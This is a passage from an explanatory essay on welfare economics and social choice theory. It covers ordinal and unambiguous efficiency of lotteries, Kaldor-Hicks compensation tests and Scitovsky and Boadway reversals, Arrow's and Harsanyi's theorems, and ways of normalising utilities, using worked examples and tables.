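- The movement reaches another lottery. Utility then never falls along the way for any function in U. Since L is undominated, it must stay level for at least one of them. But U is relatively open, so a small change to that function makes utility fall, which is a contradiction.
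- The movement leaves the set of lotteries at once. Another hyperplane, touching that set at L, then provides a function for which L is a best lottery but utility falls in the original direction. That function belongs to W, which is again a contradiction.

Carroll gives a single-person counterexample for each of the main conditions. In the one without convexity, the planner knows that the person isn't indifferent between a and b but not which they prefer. An even lottery over the two is undominated, because any other lottery is worse if the person prefers the outcome it makes less likely. Yet the even lottery isn't the best one for any of the possible utility functions, since the person would rather have their favourite for certain.

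Relative openness fails if the person either prefers b to a, or is indifferent between a and b and prefers c to both. Under every possible utility function, either b or c is better than a, yet choosing a for certain is undominated. An alternative that includes c might be terrible, because the person may prefer b to a and detest c, and one that includes only a and b might be no improvement, because the person may be indifferent between them.

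The last counterexample has infinitely many options. Someone chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and has utility αx − βx², where α and β are unknown positive numbers. Choosing 0 is undominated, because any other lottery is worse if β is large enough compared with α. But for any fixed α and β, a small enough positive x is better than 0.

### Efficient for some utilities, or for all of them?

McLennan's theorem guarantees that an ordinally efficient lottery is efficient for some utilities that fit the rankings. Heo and colleagues object that people may not actually have those utilities, so they call ordinal efficiency "ambiguous efficiency". They propose replacing it with unambiguous efficiency, which requires a lottery to be efficient for all utilities that fit the rankings. Allan Gibbard used the same standard for voting in 1977.

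Their example has three people who all rank a above b above c, with one of each object to assign.

| | Present lottery: chances of a, b, c | Alternative: chances of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Persons 2 and 3, each | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |

The present lottery is ordinally efficient, as every lottery is when people have identical strict rankings, because raising one person's chance of a, or of a or b, always lowers somebody else's. But suppose person 1 values the objects at 1, 0.9 and 0, while the others value them at 1, 0.1 and 0. Moving to the alternative raises person 1's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.9 and the others' from 0.3 to 0.5. Everybody gains, but the rankings alone are not enough to identify the change as an improvement.

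The two standards correspond to the two historical wordings of Pareto's idea. Ordinal efficiency follows Pareto's own wording and rejects a lottery only if another is better, by stochastic dominance, for everyone whose lottery changes. Unambiguous efficiency follows the other wording and requires that any change give at least one person a lottery that their present one dominates. The two wordings are not equivalent here because stochastic dominance leaves many pairs of lotteries unranked.

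The stronger criterion conflicts with equal treatment. Heo and colleagues prove that, in an unambiguously efficient assignment, no two people can both have a chance of getting the same three objects. If they rank the three objects differently, both can gain by trading some of their chances. If they rank them the same way, one can trade some chance of the best and worst objects for some of the other's chance of the middle one, and for some utilities both gain. Three people with identical rankings therefore cannot each have a one-third chance of every object.

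Keeping the equal lottery can mean giving up large gains. Suppose n people rank n objects in the same order, and set each person's utility at 1 for the best object and 0 for the worst. Person 1 values the second-best object almost as much as the best, while everyone else cares about little except the best. Under an equal lottery, person 1's expected utility is close to 2/n. Person 1 can raise it almost to 1 by trading chances with the others, without harming anyone. With 100 people, it would rise from about 0.02 to nearly 1.

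The example shows a worst case, and the planner cannot tell from rankings whether it applies. If everybody has the same utilities as well as the same ranking, the equal lottery is efficient, because no reassignment can raise the sum of their utilities. An assignment that is not unambiguously efficient may therefore still be efficient. The planner has to decide whether avoiding a possible loss justifies treating people with identical rankings differently.

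Heo and colleagues also identify procedures that meet the criterion, which they call hierarchies of monarchies and diarchies. At each step, either one person takes the best lottery still available, or a weighted coin decides which of two people picks first. The procedure may select a pair only when no object has been partly given away. Suppose persons 1 and 2 both want object a most, and person 2 has a two-thirds chance of picking first. Person 1 gets a one-third chance of a and a two-thirds chance of their second choice, e. Person 2 gets a two-thirds chance of a and a one-third chance of their second choice, b. Objects b and e are now partly given away, so a single person must choose next. In the paper's example, that person takes the remaining two-thirds of b and one-third of c.

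According to their main theorem, these are the only unambiguously efficient procedures under which no one can gain by misreporting and which satisfy three further conditions. Renaming the objects must not matter. If someone changes their report and their own lottery stays the same, everyone else's lottery must stay the same too. Changing how someone ranks the objects below a given object must not affect who gets that object.

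These procedures leave little room for chance. If three people all rank a above b above c, two of them might toss a coin for a and b, but the third then gets c for certain. Random serial dictatorship can also meet the criterion, but only if the order of turns is fixed except for a possible swap of two neighbours. Ordinal efficiency allows somewhat more randomness, including any shuffling of three neighbours. Voting leaves no such room, because Gibbard proved that a voting scheme must follow one person's wishes if it uses only rankings, is efficient for all utilities that fit them, and gives no one a reason to misreport.

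This objection applies to the claim that no further improvement exists, not to using the Pareto test to approve a particular change. If a lottery ordinally dominates the present one, everyone can accept it without revealing any utilities.

### Ranking the improvements themselves

One extra question can reveal some improvements that rankings don't show, without asking anyone to give a number or compare their gain with anyone else's. In the three-person example, the planner could ask each person whether they would rather have b for certain or an even chance of a or c. Person 1 would choose b and the others would choose the gamble. If all three maximise expected utility, these answers show that the move to the alternative benefits each of them.

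Another approach is to ask about strength of preference directly. Gerasimou (2020), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, considers people who can say whether they prefer a to b more than they prefer c to d, but not how much more. Their answers rank the improvements from one option to another as well as the options themselves. These answers may not match their choices between lotteries. A cautious person may choose b for certain over an even chance of a or c, even if the improvement from b to a feels larger than the improvement from c to b. Gerasimou cites this mixing of intensity with attitudes to risk as a reason to doubt that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities measure how strongly people feel.

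Gerasimou uses the rankings of improvements to choose between allocations that are already Pareto-optimal. Take three football fans and three tickets, with these valuations:

| Ticket | Fan 1 | Fan 2 | Fan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | $2,000 | $100 | $20 |
| a₂ | $1,500 | $40 | $30 |
| a₃ | $800 | $20 | $50 |

Fan 3 should get a₃, but fans 1 and 2 both want a₁, and giving it to either of them is Pareto-optimal. Adding up the valuations favours fan 1, who values a₁ at $500 more than a₂, while fan 2 values it at $60 more. Gerasimou instead compares how each fan ranks the improvement from a₂ to a₁ among their own possible improvements. Fan 1 ranks it below the improvement from a₃ to a₂, while fan 2 ranks it above, so fan 2 gets a₁.

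The general criterion, intensity-efficiency, compares Pareto-optimal allocations that differ by swaps of two items between pairs of people. One allocation is better if, in every such pair, the item both people prefer goes to the person who ranks the improvement from the other item at least as high as the other person does, and strictly higher in at least one pair. Moving to the better allocation isn't a Pareto improvement, because the person who gives up the preferred item is worse off.

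The criterion therefore requires an interpersonal comparison. Gerasimou assumes that if one person ranks an improvement higher than another person ranks theirs, the first person's preference is stronger. He argues that everyone's ordering should have equal standing because the orderings are all the information there is. This is a reason not to favour either fan, but it doesn't show that equal places in two people's orderings represent equal gains. Fan 2 might care very little about football and still rank the step to a₁ high among a set of trivial improvements.

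Where people accept the assumption, it narrows the choice considerably. Gerasimou examined all 1,728 possible combinations of preferences for three people and three items, and a random sample of one million combinations each for four people and four items and for five people and five items.

| People and items | Average number of Pareto-optimal allocations | Average number of intensity-efficient ones |
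|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.72 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 5.51 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 12.24 | 2.39 |

With three people, an intensity-efficient allocation always exists. With four or more, the comparisons can form a cycle, as majority votes can, so that every allocation is worse than some other. In the simulations, this happens in two cases in a million with four people and fewer than two in 10,000 with five. These figures assume that nobody regards two improvements as equally large.

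Some comparisons between improvements follow from the ranking itself. If someone prefers a to b and b to c, the step from c to a must be larger than the step from b to a, so there is no need to ask which is larger. Once someone has ranked n items, n(n − 1)/2 − 2 further questions are enough to order all the improvements, which is four questions for four items and 43 for ten, though some require a choice among several improvements. Gerasimou also extends random serial dictatorship so that it replaces the usual result with one that is better by the intensity criterion whenever it can. People have no reason to misreport their rankings under the ordinary procedure, but under the extended one they may gain by misreporting intensities, since placing the step up to a contested item higher can help them get it.

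## Can hypothetical compensation extend the test to changes with losers?

By asking whether the winners could compensate the losers, we can assess many changes that the Pareto test leaves undecided. But the answers can contradict each other, and the losers are still worse off if nobody actually compensates them.

The idea grew out of an argument about the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on imported grain that Parliament repealed in 1846. Repeal helped people who bought bread but hurt landowners, so it was not a Pareto improvement. In 1938 the economist Roy Harrod objected that economists who followed Robbins strictly could not recommend repeal or any other policy. HET Website's *The Paretian System* quotes him as saying that they would be "completely stultified" as advisers.

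Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that the economist only has to show that the rest of the community would still gain after fully compensating everyone who lost. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, quotes his view that whether landlords should actually be compensated is a political question. Hicks (1939) took up the idea in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*. He compared adding up people's satisfactions to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Even weighting every reading equally is only one possible choice.

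Compensation seems to avoid this problem because it consists of goods or money, not satisfaction. Each loser's own ranking determines how much is enough.

### Kaldor's test and Hicks's test

Each test compares one state with everything people could reach from the other by redistributing goods or money, including the option of redistributing nothing.

- A move from x to y passes Kaldor's test if some redistribution from y is a Pareto improvement on x.
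- A move from x to y passes Hicks's test if no redistribution from x is a Pareto improvement on y.

A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners could pay the losers to accept it. It passes Hicks's test if the losers could not pay the winners to give it up. A change therefore passes Hicks's test exactly when the reverse change fails Kaldor's. Hicks's 1939 article used Kaldor's version, although the other test is now named after him.

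In the office example, moving from W to Y suits Ana and Ben but leaves Chloe with her worst option. The move passes Kaldor's test if Ana and Ben could pay Chloe enough to make Y at least as good as W for her, and at least one of them would still gain. Their rankings of S, W, X and Y don't show whether this is possible. Applying the test requires their rankings of the options with various payments attached. These rankings are still ordinal but much harder to collect.

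### When each state beats the other

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that two states can each pass Kaldor's test against the other. In this example, the first number in each pair is Adam's utility and the second is Eve's.

| State | Actual utilities | Utilities that redistribution could reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 5) | (9, 3) |
| B | (8, 2) | (6, 6) |

Moving from A to B passes the compensation test because redistribution from B could reach (6, 6), which both people prefer to A's (5, 5). Moving back also passes because redistribution from A could reach (9, 3), which both prefer to B's (8, 2). As in the ordinary Pareto test, only the order of each person's own numbers matters.

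The reversal can occur when a change produces more of one good and less of another. Suppose Adam always finds a bottle of wine as good as two loaves of bread, while Eve finds a loaf as good as two bottles.

| | Adam has | Eve has | Possible redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain year | 8 loaves, 6 bottles | 4 loaves | Adam 6 bottles, Eve 12 loaves |
| Grape year | 4 bottles | 6 loaves, 8 bottles | Adam 11 bottles, Eve 6 loaves and 1 bottle |

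In the grain year bread is plentiful, and Adam has most of it, though he prefers wine. In the grape year wine is plentiful, and Eve has most of it. The redistribution in each row would give both people something they prefer to what they actually have in the other row. For example, Adam would rather have 11 bottles of wine than his grain-year holding, which is worth 10 bottles to him.

Scitovsky's remedy was to require a move to pass both Kaldor's test and Hicks's. Neither the move from A to B nor the move back passes this double test, so it leaves the two states unranked.

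This prevents two states from beating each other, but it doesn't make longer chains consistent. Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, showed that a move from one state to a second and a move from the second to a third can both pass when the direct move from the first to the third does not. A chain can even return to its starting point:

| State | Actual utilities | Utilities that redistribution could reach |
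|---|---|---|
| C | (5, 5) | (3, 9) |
| D | (8, 2) | (6, 6) |
| E | (2, 8) | (9, 3) |

This example assumes that these are the only outcomes available from each state. Moving from C to D passes Kaldor's test because (6, 6) is better for both people than (5, 5), and it passes Hicks's test because neither outcome available from C is a Pareto improvement on (8, 2). The moves from D to E and from E back to C pass both tests in the same way, because E could reach (9, 3) and C could reach (3, 9). A government that made every change that passed the double test would cycle through the three states indefinitely.

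Circles can arise because each comparison sets the actual distribution in one state against the possible distributions in another, and the actual distribution changes at every step. In 1950 Paul Samuelson proposed comparing all the possible distributions in both states. On his criterion, y is better than x only if the utility frontier of y, the outer boundary of the utility combinations that redistribution could reach, lies entirely outside that of x. This rules out circles, but it leaves the states unranked when their frontiers cross, as they do for the grain and grape years.

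### Adding up money valuations

Economists usually apply these ideas by putting a money value on each person's gain or loss. A winner's compensating variation is the most money they could give up after the change and still be as well off as before. A loser's is negative, and its size is the least money they would need to be as well off as before. If the sum across everyone is positive, it seems that the winners could pay the losers enough to compensate them and still be better off.

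That inference can fail because the valuations use the new prices, which actual compensation could change. Suppose Adam and Eve have ten loaves and ten bottles of wine between them, and a loaf always costs £1. At first, Adam has six loaves and all the wine, and Eve has four loaves. After the change, Adam has four bottles and Eve has everything else. Both allocations are Pareto-optimal and the totals are the same, so the change fails Kaldor's test.

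After the change, wine sells for 50p a bottle, the rate at which Eve is willing to trade it for bread. Her goods are worth £13, and £4 would buy her old position, so her compensating variation is £9. Adam's old holding was as good to him as 13 bottles, which now cost £6.50. He has £2 worth of wine, so he needs another £4.50, and his compensating variation is −£4.50. The two variations sum to £4.50, but no payment could produce that surplus, because Adam would need 13 bottles and only ten exist.

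Reversing the change also gives a positive sum. Wine then costs £2 a bottle, the rate at which Adam will trade it. He could give up £18, while Eve would need £9 in compensation. Robin Boadway discovered this paradox in 1974, and the New Palgrave entry describes it as usual when relative prices change and people switch to cheaper goods.

*The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations* (Blackorby and Donaldson, 1990) concludes that if governments can make lump-sum transfers, the sum is positive for every change whose winners could fully compensate the losers and still gain, but it can also be positive when they could not. To rule out reversals and inconsistent chains, households would need almost identical preferences of a special kind. Roughly, rich and poor households would all have to divide an extra pound among goods in the same way, which real households don't do.

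Blackorby and Donaldson also reject the ethical judgement behind the sum, which counts a pound equally whoever gains or loses it. *Incorporating Social Welfare in Program-Evaluation and Treatment Choice* (2021) points out that this assumes extra income has the same social value at every income level. The sum therefore includes an interpersonal comparison, even though each number in it comes from one person's preferences.

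Which part of a trade counts as "efficient" also depends on the unit used to measure value. Ellerman (2014), in *On a fallacy in the Kaldor–Hicks efficiency–equity analysis*, discusses a sale in which John pays Mary 75 cents for an apple that is worth a dollar to him and 50 cents to her. Measured in money, handing over the apple creates 50 cents of value and the payment merely redistributes value. Measured in apples, handing over the apple creates no value, but the payment creates three-quarters of an apple, because 75 cents is worth one and a half apples to Mary and only three-quarters of one to John. The complete trade is a Pareto improvement in either unit.

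### A larger total that leaves everyone worse off

A move can pass Kaldor's test even if nobody gains. Suppose Adam has ten bottles and Eve has ten loaves. A new way of organising production yields one more loaf but leaves Adam with the 11 loaves and Eve with the ten bottles. Both are much worse off, since each now has the good they value less. The move still passes, because redistribution could give Adam the ten bottles and Eve the 11 loaves.

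In a draft paper, Lozada (2021) proves that in any economy with production, a change passes Kaldor's test if it produces more of some good and no less of any other, however the goods are actually distributed. Redistribution could always restore what each person had before and give the extra to somebody.

Hicks's test rejects the move, because doing nothing is better for both people. But it also rejects the move back, which benefits both, because redistributing the 11 loaves and ten bottles could have made them even better off. The double test can therefore reject an actual Pareto improvement. Samuelson's criterion passes the harmful move, because the larger total has the outer frontier. Adding up compensating variations does exclude the harmful move, because a positive sum requires at least one winner.

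The example depends on the goods ending up with the wrong people. If Adam and Eve could trade freely, they would swap the goods back. Lozada's result cannot arise when the new allocation is Pareto-optimal for the new totals. The result matters most where people cannot trade what they receive.

### Do reversals matter in practice?

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis, which compares a project's total gains and losses in money, reply that these contradictions, called Scitovsky reversals, are rare. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012) argued in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* that if production possibilities stay the same, reversals occur only with inferior goods, which people buy less of as they grow richer. If production possibilities change, they argued, reversals occur only if the old and new production frontiers cross. They called that case myopic because it ignores the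 wider range of things an economy could produce.

A year later the same three economists corrected their claim about inferior goods in an erratum, *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods*. Even if Scitovsky's reversals are rare, Boadway's paradox can occur without them, and it affects the money sums that analysts use in practice.

A better defence is that many projects are too small to change prices noticeably. The New Palgrave entry confirms that adding up valuations is consistent when relative prices stay the same, so it is unlikely to give inconsistent results for a footbridge. But the repeal of the Corn Laws, Kaldor's own example, was meant to change the price of bread, so this defence does not cover it.

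### Would everyone gain in the long run?

Hicks put forward another defence in 1941, based on the combined effect of many decisions. Someone who loses from one project may gain from the next, so a society that keeps adopting projects with positive net benefits might eventually make everybody better off. Zerbe and Scott defend cost-benefit analysis on these grounds in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*.

Even when gains and losses fall at random, a series of projects can leave some people worse off. Suppose in each project a random half of the population gain £300 and the other half lose £200 each, independently of earlier projects. After ten projects, about 17% of people are worse off than at the start. After 100, about 1.8% are, or 18,000 people in a city of a million. But if the same half lose every time, each of them is £20,000 poorer after 100 projects.

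In *Harming Irreparably*, DeMartino argues that the long-run argument requires losses to be small enough that no one is ruined before the gains arrive, to fall more or less at random, and to be the kind that money can make up for. DeMartino argues that large economic reforms often break these conditions, since people can lose their lives, their communities or their ability to earn a living. If no payment would make up for someone's loss, the change fails Kaldor's test, applied strictly, and an analyst who enters a finite sum for that loss is no longer applying the test.

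The same people may also lose repeatedly, because valuations depend on wealth. Lozada points out that a theft can pass Kaldor's test if the thief is rich enough to have paid the owner's price, but the same theft would fail if the thief were too poor to pay it.

The economist Deirdre McCloskey, whom DeMartino quotes, asks whether anyone would choose to be born into a society that banned every innovation that left anyone worse off and stayed at $3 a day, rather than one that allowed innovation and reached $137 a day. This is a strong argument against giving every loser a veto but a much weaker one against paying losers, and McCloskey's own example allows for a social safety net like Norway's.

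### Compensation that nobody pays

Paying every loser may be impractical. Schmitz and Zerbe, in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis*, warn that the cost of arranging compensation can turn a highly desirable project into a highly undesirable one. Suppose a project brings gains of £10 million and losses of £8 million, and finding and paying the losers costs £3 million. The winners' gains would not cover both the losses and that cost, so the project fails Kaldor's test once the test includes the cost. In 1939, Hicks similarly wanted economists to judge a reform together with the best available method of compensation, and expected them to reject many reforms with small gains as a result.

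Hicks also admitted that past reforms had usually gone ahead without compensation, so economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He still did not think that losers should always be compensated, because he saw this as a question of distribution, on which people's interests conflict. Kaldor took a similar position. On the most modest reading, their tests only identify changes that would make compensation possible and leave the decision to politicians.

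But people use the tests to recommend changes, and Sen asked why the mere possibility of compensation should make a change an improvement. If Ana and Ben pay Chloe enough to accept Y, the move and the payment together are an ordinary Pareto improvement on W, and nobody needs Kaldor's test to approve them. If they don't pay, Chloe gets her worst option without compensation. Anyone who still recommends the move has to judge that Ana's and Ben's gains outweigh her loss, which is the kind of comparison Kaldor and Hicks were trying to avoid.

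## What does the test leave undecided, and what must be added to decide it?

The Pareto test cannot rank two options whenever one person prefers the first and someone else prefers the second. To choose between them, a group must either compare one person's gain with another's loss or replace that comparison with a procedure, such as a vote or a coin toss.

Large groups will nearly always need more than the Pareto test if people's preferences are unrelated. Suppose n people each rank two options at random, independently and without ties. Each of the others has a one-in-two chance of agreeing with the first person, so everyone agrees with probability 2¹⁻ⁿ. That is 25% for three people, about 0.2% for ten and about two in a million for 20. If ten people rank ten options in this way, the test eliminates fewer than 1% of the options on average.

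Voting theorists call this model impartial culture, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) describes it as highly unrealistic. Real preferences are correlated, but the effect on unanimity depends on the kind of correlation. The table compares independent preferences with two groups where any two members agree 82% of the time. In the "popular option" group, each person separately has a 90% chance of preferring the same option. In the "common interest" group, a common interest makes everyone agree 64% of the time, and otherwise people's preferences are independent.

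| Number of people | Independent | Popular option | Common interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 35% | 64% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.003% | 64% |

A few scattered dissenters make unanimity rare in a large group, even when most people agree on most questions. Opposed interests make it rarer still. Two people who each care only about their own share of a fixed sum will rank any two divisions of it in opposite order. If two people's strict rankings of all the options are exact opposites, no Pareto improvement is possible, however many other people there are.

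### Who gets the $100?

The test can also approve several changes without choosing between them. Suppose an AI system finds $100 that belongs to nobody, and can keep it, give it to Alice or give it to Bob. Alice and Bob each want the money, and neither minds the other having it. Giving it to either of them is a Pareto improvement on keeping it.

Once Alice has the money, moving it to Bob would make her worse off and so fail the test, although giving it to Bob in the first place would have passed. An AI that adopts every Pareto improvement as it comes up will therefore give the money to whichever person someone proposes first. This lets whoever controls the order of proposals decide who gets the money, even though no step harms anyone.

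If the AI can split the $100 between the two people, there are 101 ways to do so in whole dollars. Each is a Pareto improvement on keeping the money, but none is a Pareto improvement on another. An even split is an obvious compromise, but a dollar may be worth more to one person than to the other, and something indivisible like a concert ticket can't be split. The same problem would arise on a much larger scale if AI systems produced new wealth that they could distribute in many ways.

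### Arrow's theorem

A group could avoid this dependence on the order of proposals by adopting a rule that ranks every pair of options consistently. Arrow's theorem shows what happens if the rule may use only people's rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings. With three people and three options there are 2,197 combinations, including those with ties.
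- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences society always shares.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five.

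Majority voting fails the second condition. Suppose person 1 ranks three options A, B, C, person 2 ranks them B, C, A, and person 3 ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

The Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it, fails the last condition. For these rankings, all three options get three points. Now suppose the rankings change to B, A, C; C, A, B; and B, C, A. Every voter still ranks A and C in the same order as before, but C now has three points and A has two.

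The proof of the theorem uses the same cycle. A group is decisive if society strictly prefers one option to another whenever every member does. The weak Pareto condition makes the whole population decisive. The proof then shows that smaller and smaller groups are decisive, using what Weymark (1984), following Sen, calls the field expansion and group contraction lemmas in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*.

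The field expansion lemma shows that a group is decisive for every pair if it can prevail against everyone else on one pair. Suppose a group can prevail for A over B, its members rank A above B and B above C, and everyone else ranks B above both A and C. Society puts A above B because the group prevails, and B above C because everyone agrees, so it must put A above C. This holds however the people outside the group rank A against C. By independence, the group is therefore decisive for A over C, and similar steps extend the result to every other pair.

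For the group contraction lemma, divide a decisive group into two parts. Members of the first part rank the options A, B, C, members of the second rank them B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks them C, A, B. The whole group prefers B to C, so society does too. There are two possibilities:

- Society ranks A at least as high as B. By transitivity it then puts A above C, although only the first part of the group prefers A to C. The first part is therefore decisive.
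- Society puts B above A, although only the second part prefers B to A. The second part is therefore decisive.

Repeating this step eventually leaves a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

The theorem does not show that cycles are common. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* cites simulations with 15 voters in which some option beats every other by a majority 98% of the time with three options and 59% with 50. It also cites a review's conclusion, based on 37 empirical studies, that majority cycles are possible but probably not widespread. A committee can often use majority voting without encountering a cycle, but the vote overrules the minority and does not establish that the majority gains more than the minority loses.

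### Treating every disagreement as a tie

In 1969 Sen described the Pareto-extension rule, which meets Arrow's other conditions by relaxing transitivity. It ranks x at least as high as y unless y is a Pareto improvement on x, so it ties every pair of options on which people disagree.

In the office example, the rule puts W above X and X above S, but it ties Y with all three. Strict social preference is still transitive. Social indifference isn't, because W ties with Y and Y ties with X, but W is above X. This blocks the proof of Arrow's theorem at the first of the two possibilities above, since a tie between A and B and a preference for B over C no longer imply that A is above C.

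If a committee treats these ties as permission to choose either option, it can move from W to Y and then from Y to X, which all three colleagues like less than W. The ties also differ from ordinary indifference. If the committee added free coffee to Y, Chloe might still prefer W, and the two options would still tie under the rule.

The rule also gives everyone a veto. If 999 people prefer x to y and one prefers y, society is indifferent. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that under any rule that meets Arrow's conditions, except that social indifference need not be transitive, there is a group whose unanimous strict preferences society adopts and whose members each have a veto. If the group is small, the rule is undemocratic. If it includes everybody, "social decision is paralyzed by the slightest controversy", as Gibbard put it (quoted in Duddy and Piggins, 2016, *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*).

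Society can instead leave disputed pairs unranked, which restores transitivity but gives up completeness. Weymark shows that this doesn't remove the vetoes. When no individual is indifferent between any two options, it leaves the same options unbeaten as the Pareto-extension rule. Under either approach, someone still has to choose among the unbeaten options.

Duddy and Piggins propose a softer alternative in which the social preference for x over y is a number between 0 and 1, equal to the share of people who prefer x. A lone dissenter among 1,000 people can then reduce the number from 1 to 0.999, but not to 0. The numbers are also weakly consistent. If 90% of people prefer x to y and 90% prefer y to z, at least 80% must prefer x to z. But the group still has to decide how high the number must be before it acts, and the number doesn't measure how much the dissenters lose.

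### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi reached a very different result by using preferences over lotteries. He assumed that each person and society as a whole rank lotteries by expected utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, combine this with a Pareto condition: the strong Pareto principle holds for lotteries, and lotteries that are equally good for everyone are equally good overall. Society must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities,

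w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where every weight is positive.

In their derivation, Alice and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, and each person's utility is 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Alice's utility for an apple is a, meaning she finds an apple as good as a lottery that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry is s. The social value is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. Let w be the social value if Alice gets a banana and Bob gets a coconut, and v the social value of the reverse.

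1. If Bob gets a coconut either way, only Alice's result matters. Giving her an apple is as good as giving her a chance a of a banana, so an apple for Alice and a coconut for Bob are worth aw. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Alice and a strawberry for Bob are worth sv.
2. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Alice an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the other, heads gives Alice an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Alice a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so the Pareto condition makes the tosses equally good.
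3. Let x be the social value of giving Alice the apple and Bob the strawberry. The first toss is worth x/2 and the second is worth (aw + sv)/2, so x = aw + sv.

The weight w is the value of giving Alice her favourite fruit and Bob his least favourite, and v is the value of doing the opposite. The weights must add up to 1, because giving both people bananas is worth 1, but the theorem does not determine how to divide that total. Alice and Bob disagree about which of the two allocations is better, so the Pareto condition allows w to be 0.5, 0.9 or 0.01.

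The choice of weights can reverse a decision. Suppose the utilities in the earlier office table also describe the colleagues' choices between lotteries. With equal weights, W is better than Y, because Chloe's gain of 9 is larger than Ana and Ben's combined loss of 6. If Chloe's weight is half that of the others, her gain counts as 4.5, which is less than their loss, so Y is better.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how adding a principle of impartiality can determine the weights. Under this principle, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in which person has which level of well-being. This puts everyone's utilities on a common scale, but it assumes that someone can already compare levels of well-being between people. Sen objected that even then, adding utilities may not be the same as adding well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units each have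 a higher total utility than one with 10 and one with 0, although total well-being is the same.

The economist Peter Diamond raised another objection in 1967, which applies to the $100. If giving the money to Alice and giving it to Bob are equally good, expected-utility theory implies that tossing a coin to decide who gets it is no better than simply giving it to one of them. Anyone who thinks the toss is better because it gives both people a chance must reject the theory as an account of society's preferences.

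### Does accepting Pareto improvements mean comparing utilities?

The Pareto condition alone does not require comparing people's utilities, because it depends only on whether each person gains or loses. Harsanyi's theorem therefore does not show that anyone who favours Pareto improvements has already agreed to make such comparisons. The theorem also assumes that a planner ranks every lottery consistently, including those on which people disagree. The rankings of those disputed lotteries determine how much of Bob's utility the planner will give up for a unit of Alice's.

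A planner can avoid the trade-offs by refusing to rank disputed pairs, but may then end up with something worse than either option. Suppose a donor can pay for a clinic in one of two towns and thinks either would be better than keeping the money. If the donor will not compare the two towns' residents, neither clinic ranks above the other, and the donor may fund neither.

A donor who chooses anyway might say that they are expressing a personal preference and making no claim about which residents gain more. Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with this, because it shows that consistent choices fit some set of weights, but not that the weights measure a fact about the residents.

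Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that John Broome thought the theorem presupposes interpersonal comparisons, while Richard Jeffrey thought they follow from it. Harsanyi held that moral agents must act as if they made such comparisons, even if the facts are insufficient. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Jacob Nebel that the theorem neither presupposes nor implies the comparisons. The derivation supports their view, since w and v are values on the social scale and no step equates a unit of Alice's well-being with a unit of Bob's.

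### Choosing the weights by formula

Normalisation sets the weights by putting everyone's utilities into a standard form. One version, relative utilitarianism, gives each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1, then adds the results. In the office example, this gives:

| | S | X | W | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Chloe | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1 | 0 |
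| Total | 0.56 | 0.78 | 2.28 | 2 |

W wins, and it would still win if we multiplied all of Ana's original numbers by 5. But the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds Z, which Ana and Ben like as little as S, and which gives Chloe a utility of −20 on her original scale. Nobody wants Z, but adding it stretches Chloe's scale, which shrinks her difference between W and Y from 1 to 0.31. Y then has the higher total.

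People can also gain by exaggerating. If Ben reports that W is as bad for him as S, W's total in the original table falls to 1.78 and Y wins.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020) argues for equalising the variance of everyone's utilities instead, on the grounds that this most plausibly gives everyone "equal say". Variance measures how widely a person's utilities spread around their average. Exaggeration tends to increase it, so equalising it partly offsets the exaggeration. In the office example, though, Ben's false report still changes the winner from W to Y when the four options count equally towards the variance, and so does adding Z.

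In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed multiplying people's gains instead of adding them, and choosing the agreement with the largest product. Each person's gain is measured from what they would have if negotiations failed. Doubling Alice's utilities doubles every product, so it doesn't affect the choice. If Alice and Bob value money in proportion to its amount, they each get $50 of the $100. But suppose Alice can credibly threaten to destroy $20 of Bob's own money if they fail to agree. Any agreement now also saves Bob $20, so the product is largest when Alice gets $60 and Bob gets $40. If she could threaten to destroy $100 of his money, she would get the full $100.

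*Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (Baccelli, 2022) argues that these methods use another kind of interpersonal comparison, though they seem to settle a group's disagreements without any. Relative utilitarianism treats the distance between a person's worst and best options as equal for everyone, and the Borda count compares how many options different people rank below a given one. Both escape Arrow's theorem by giving up independence, which lets them use information about other options to compare people.

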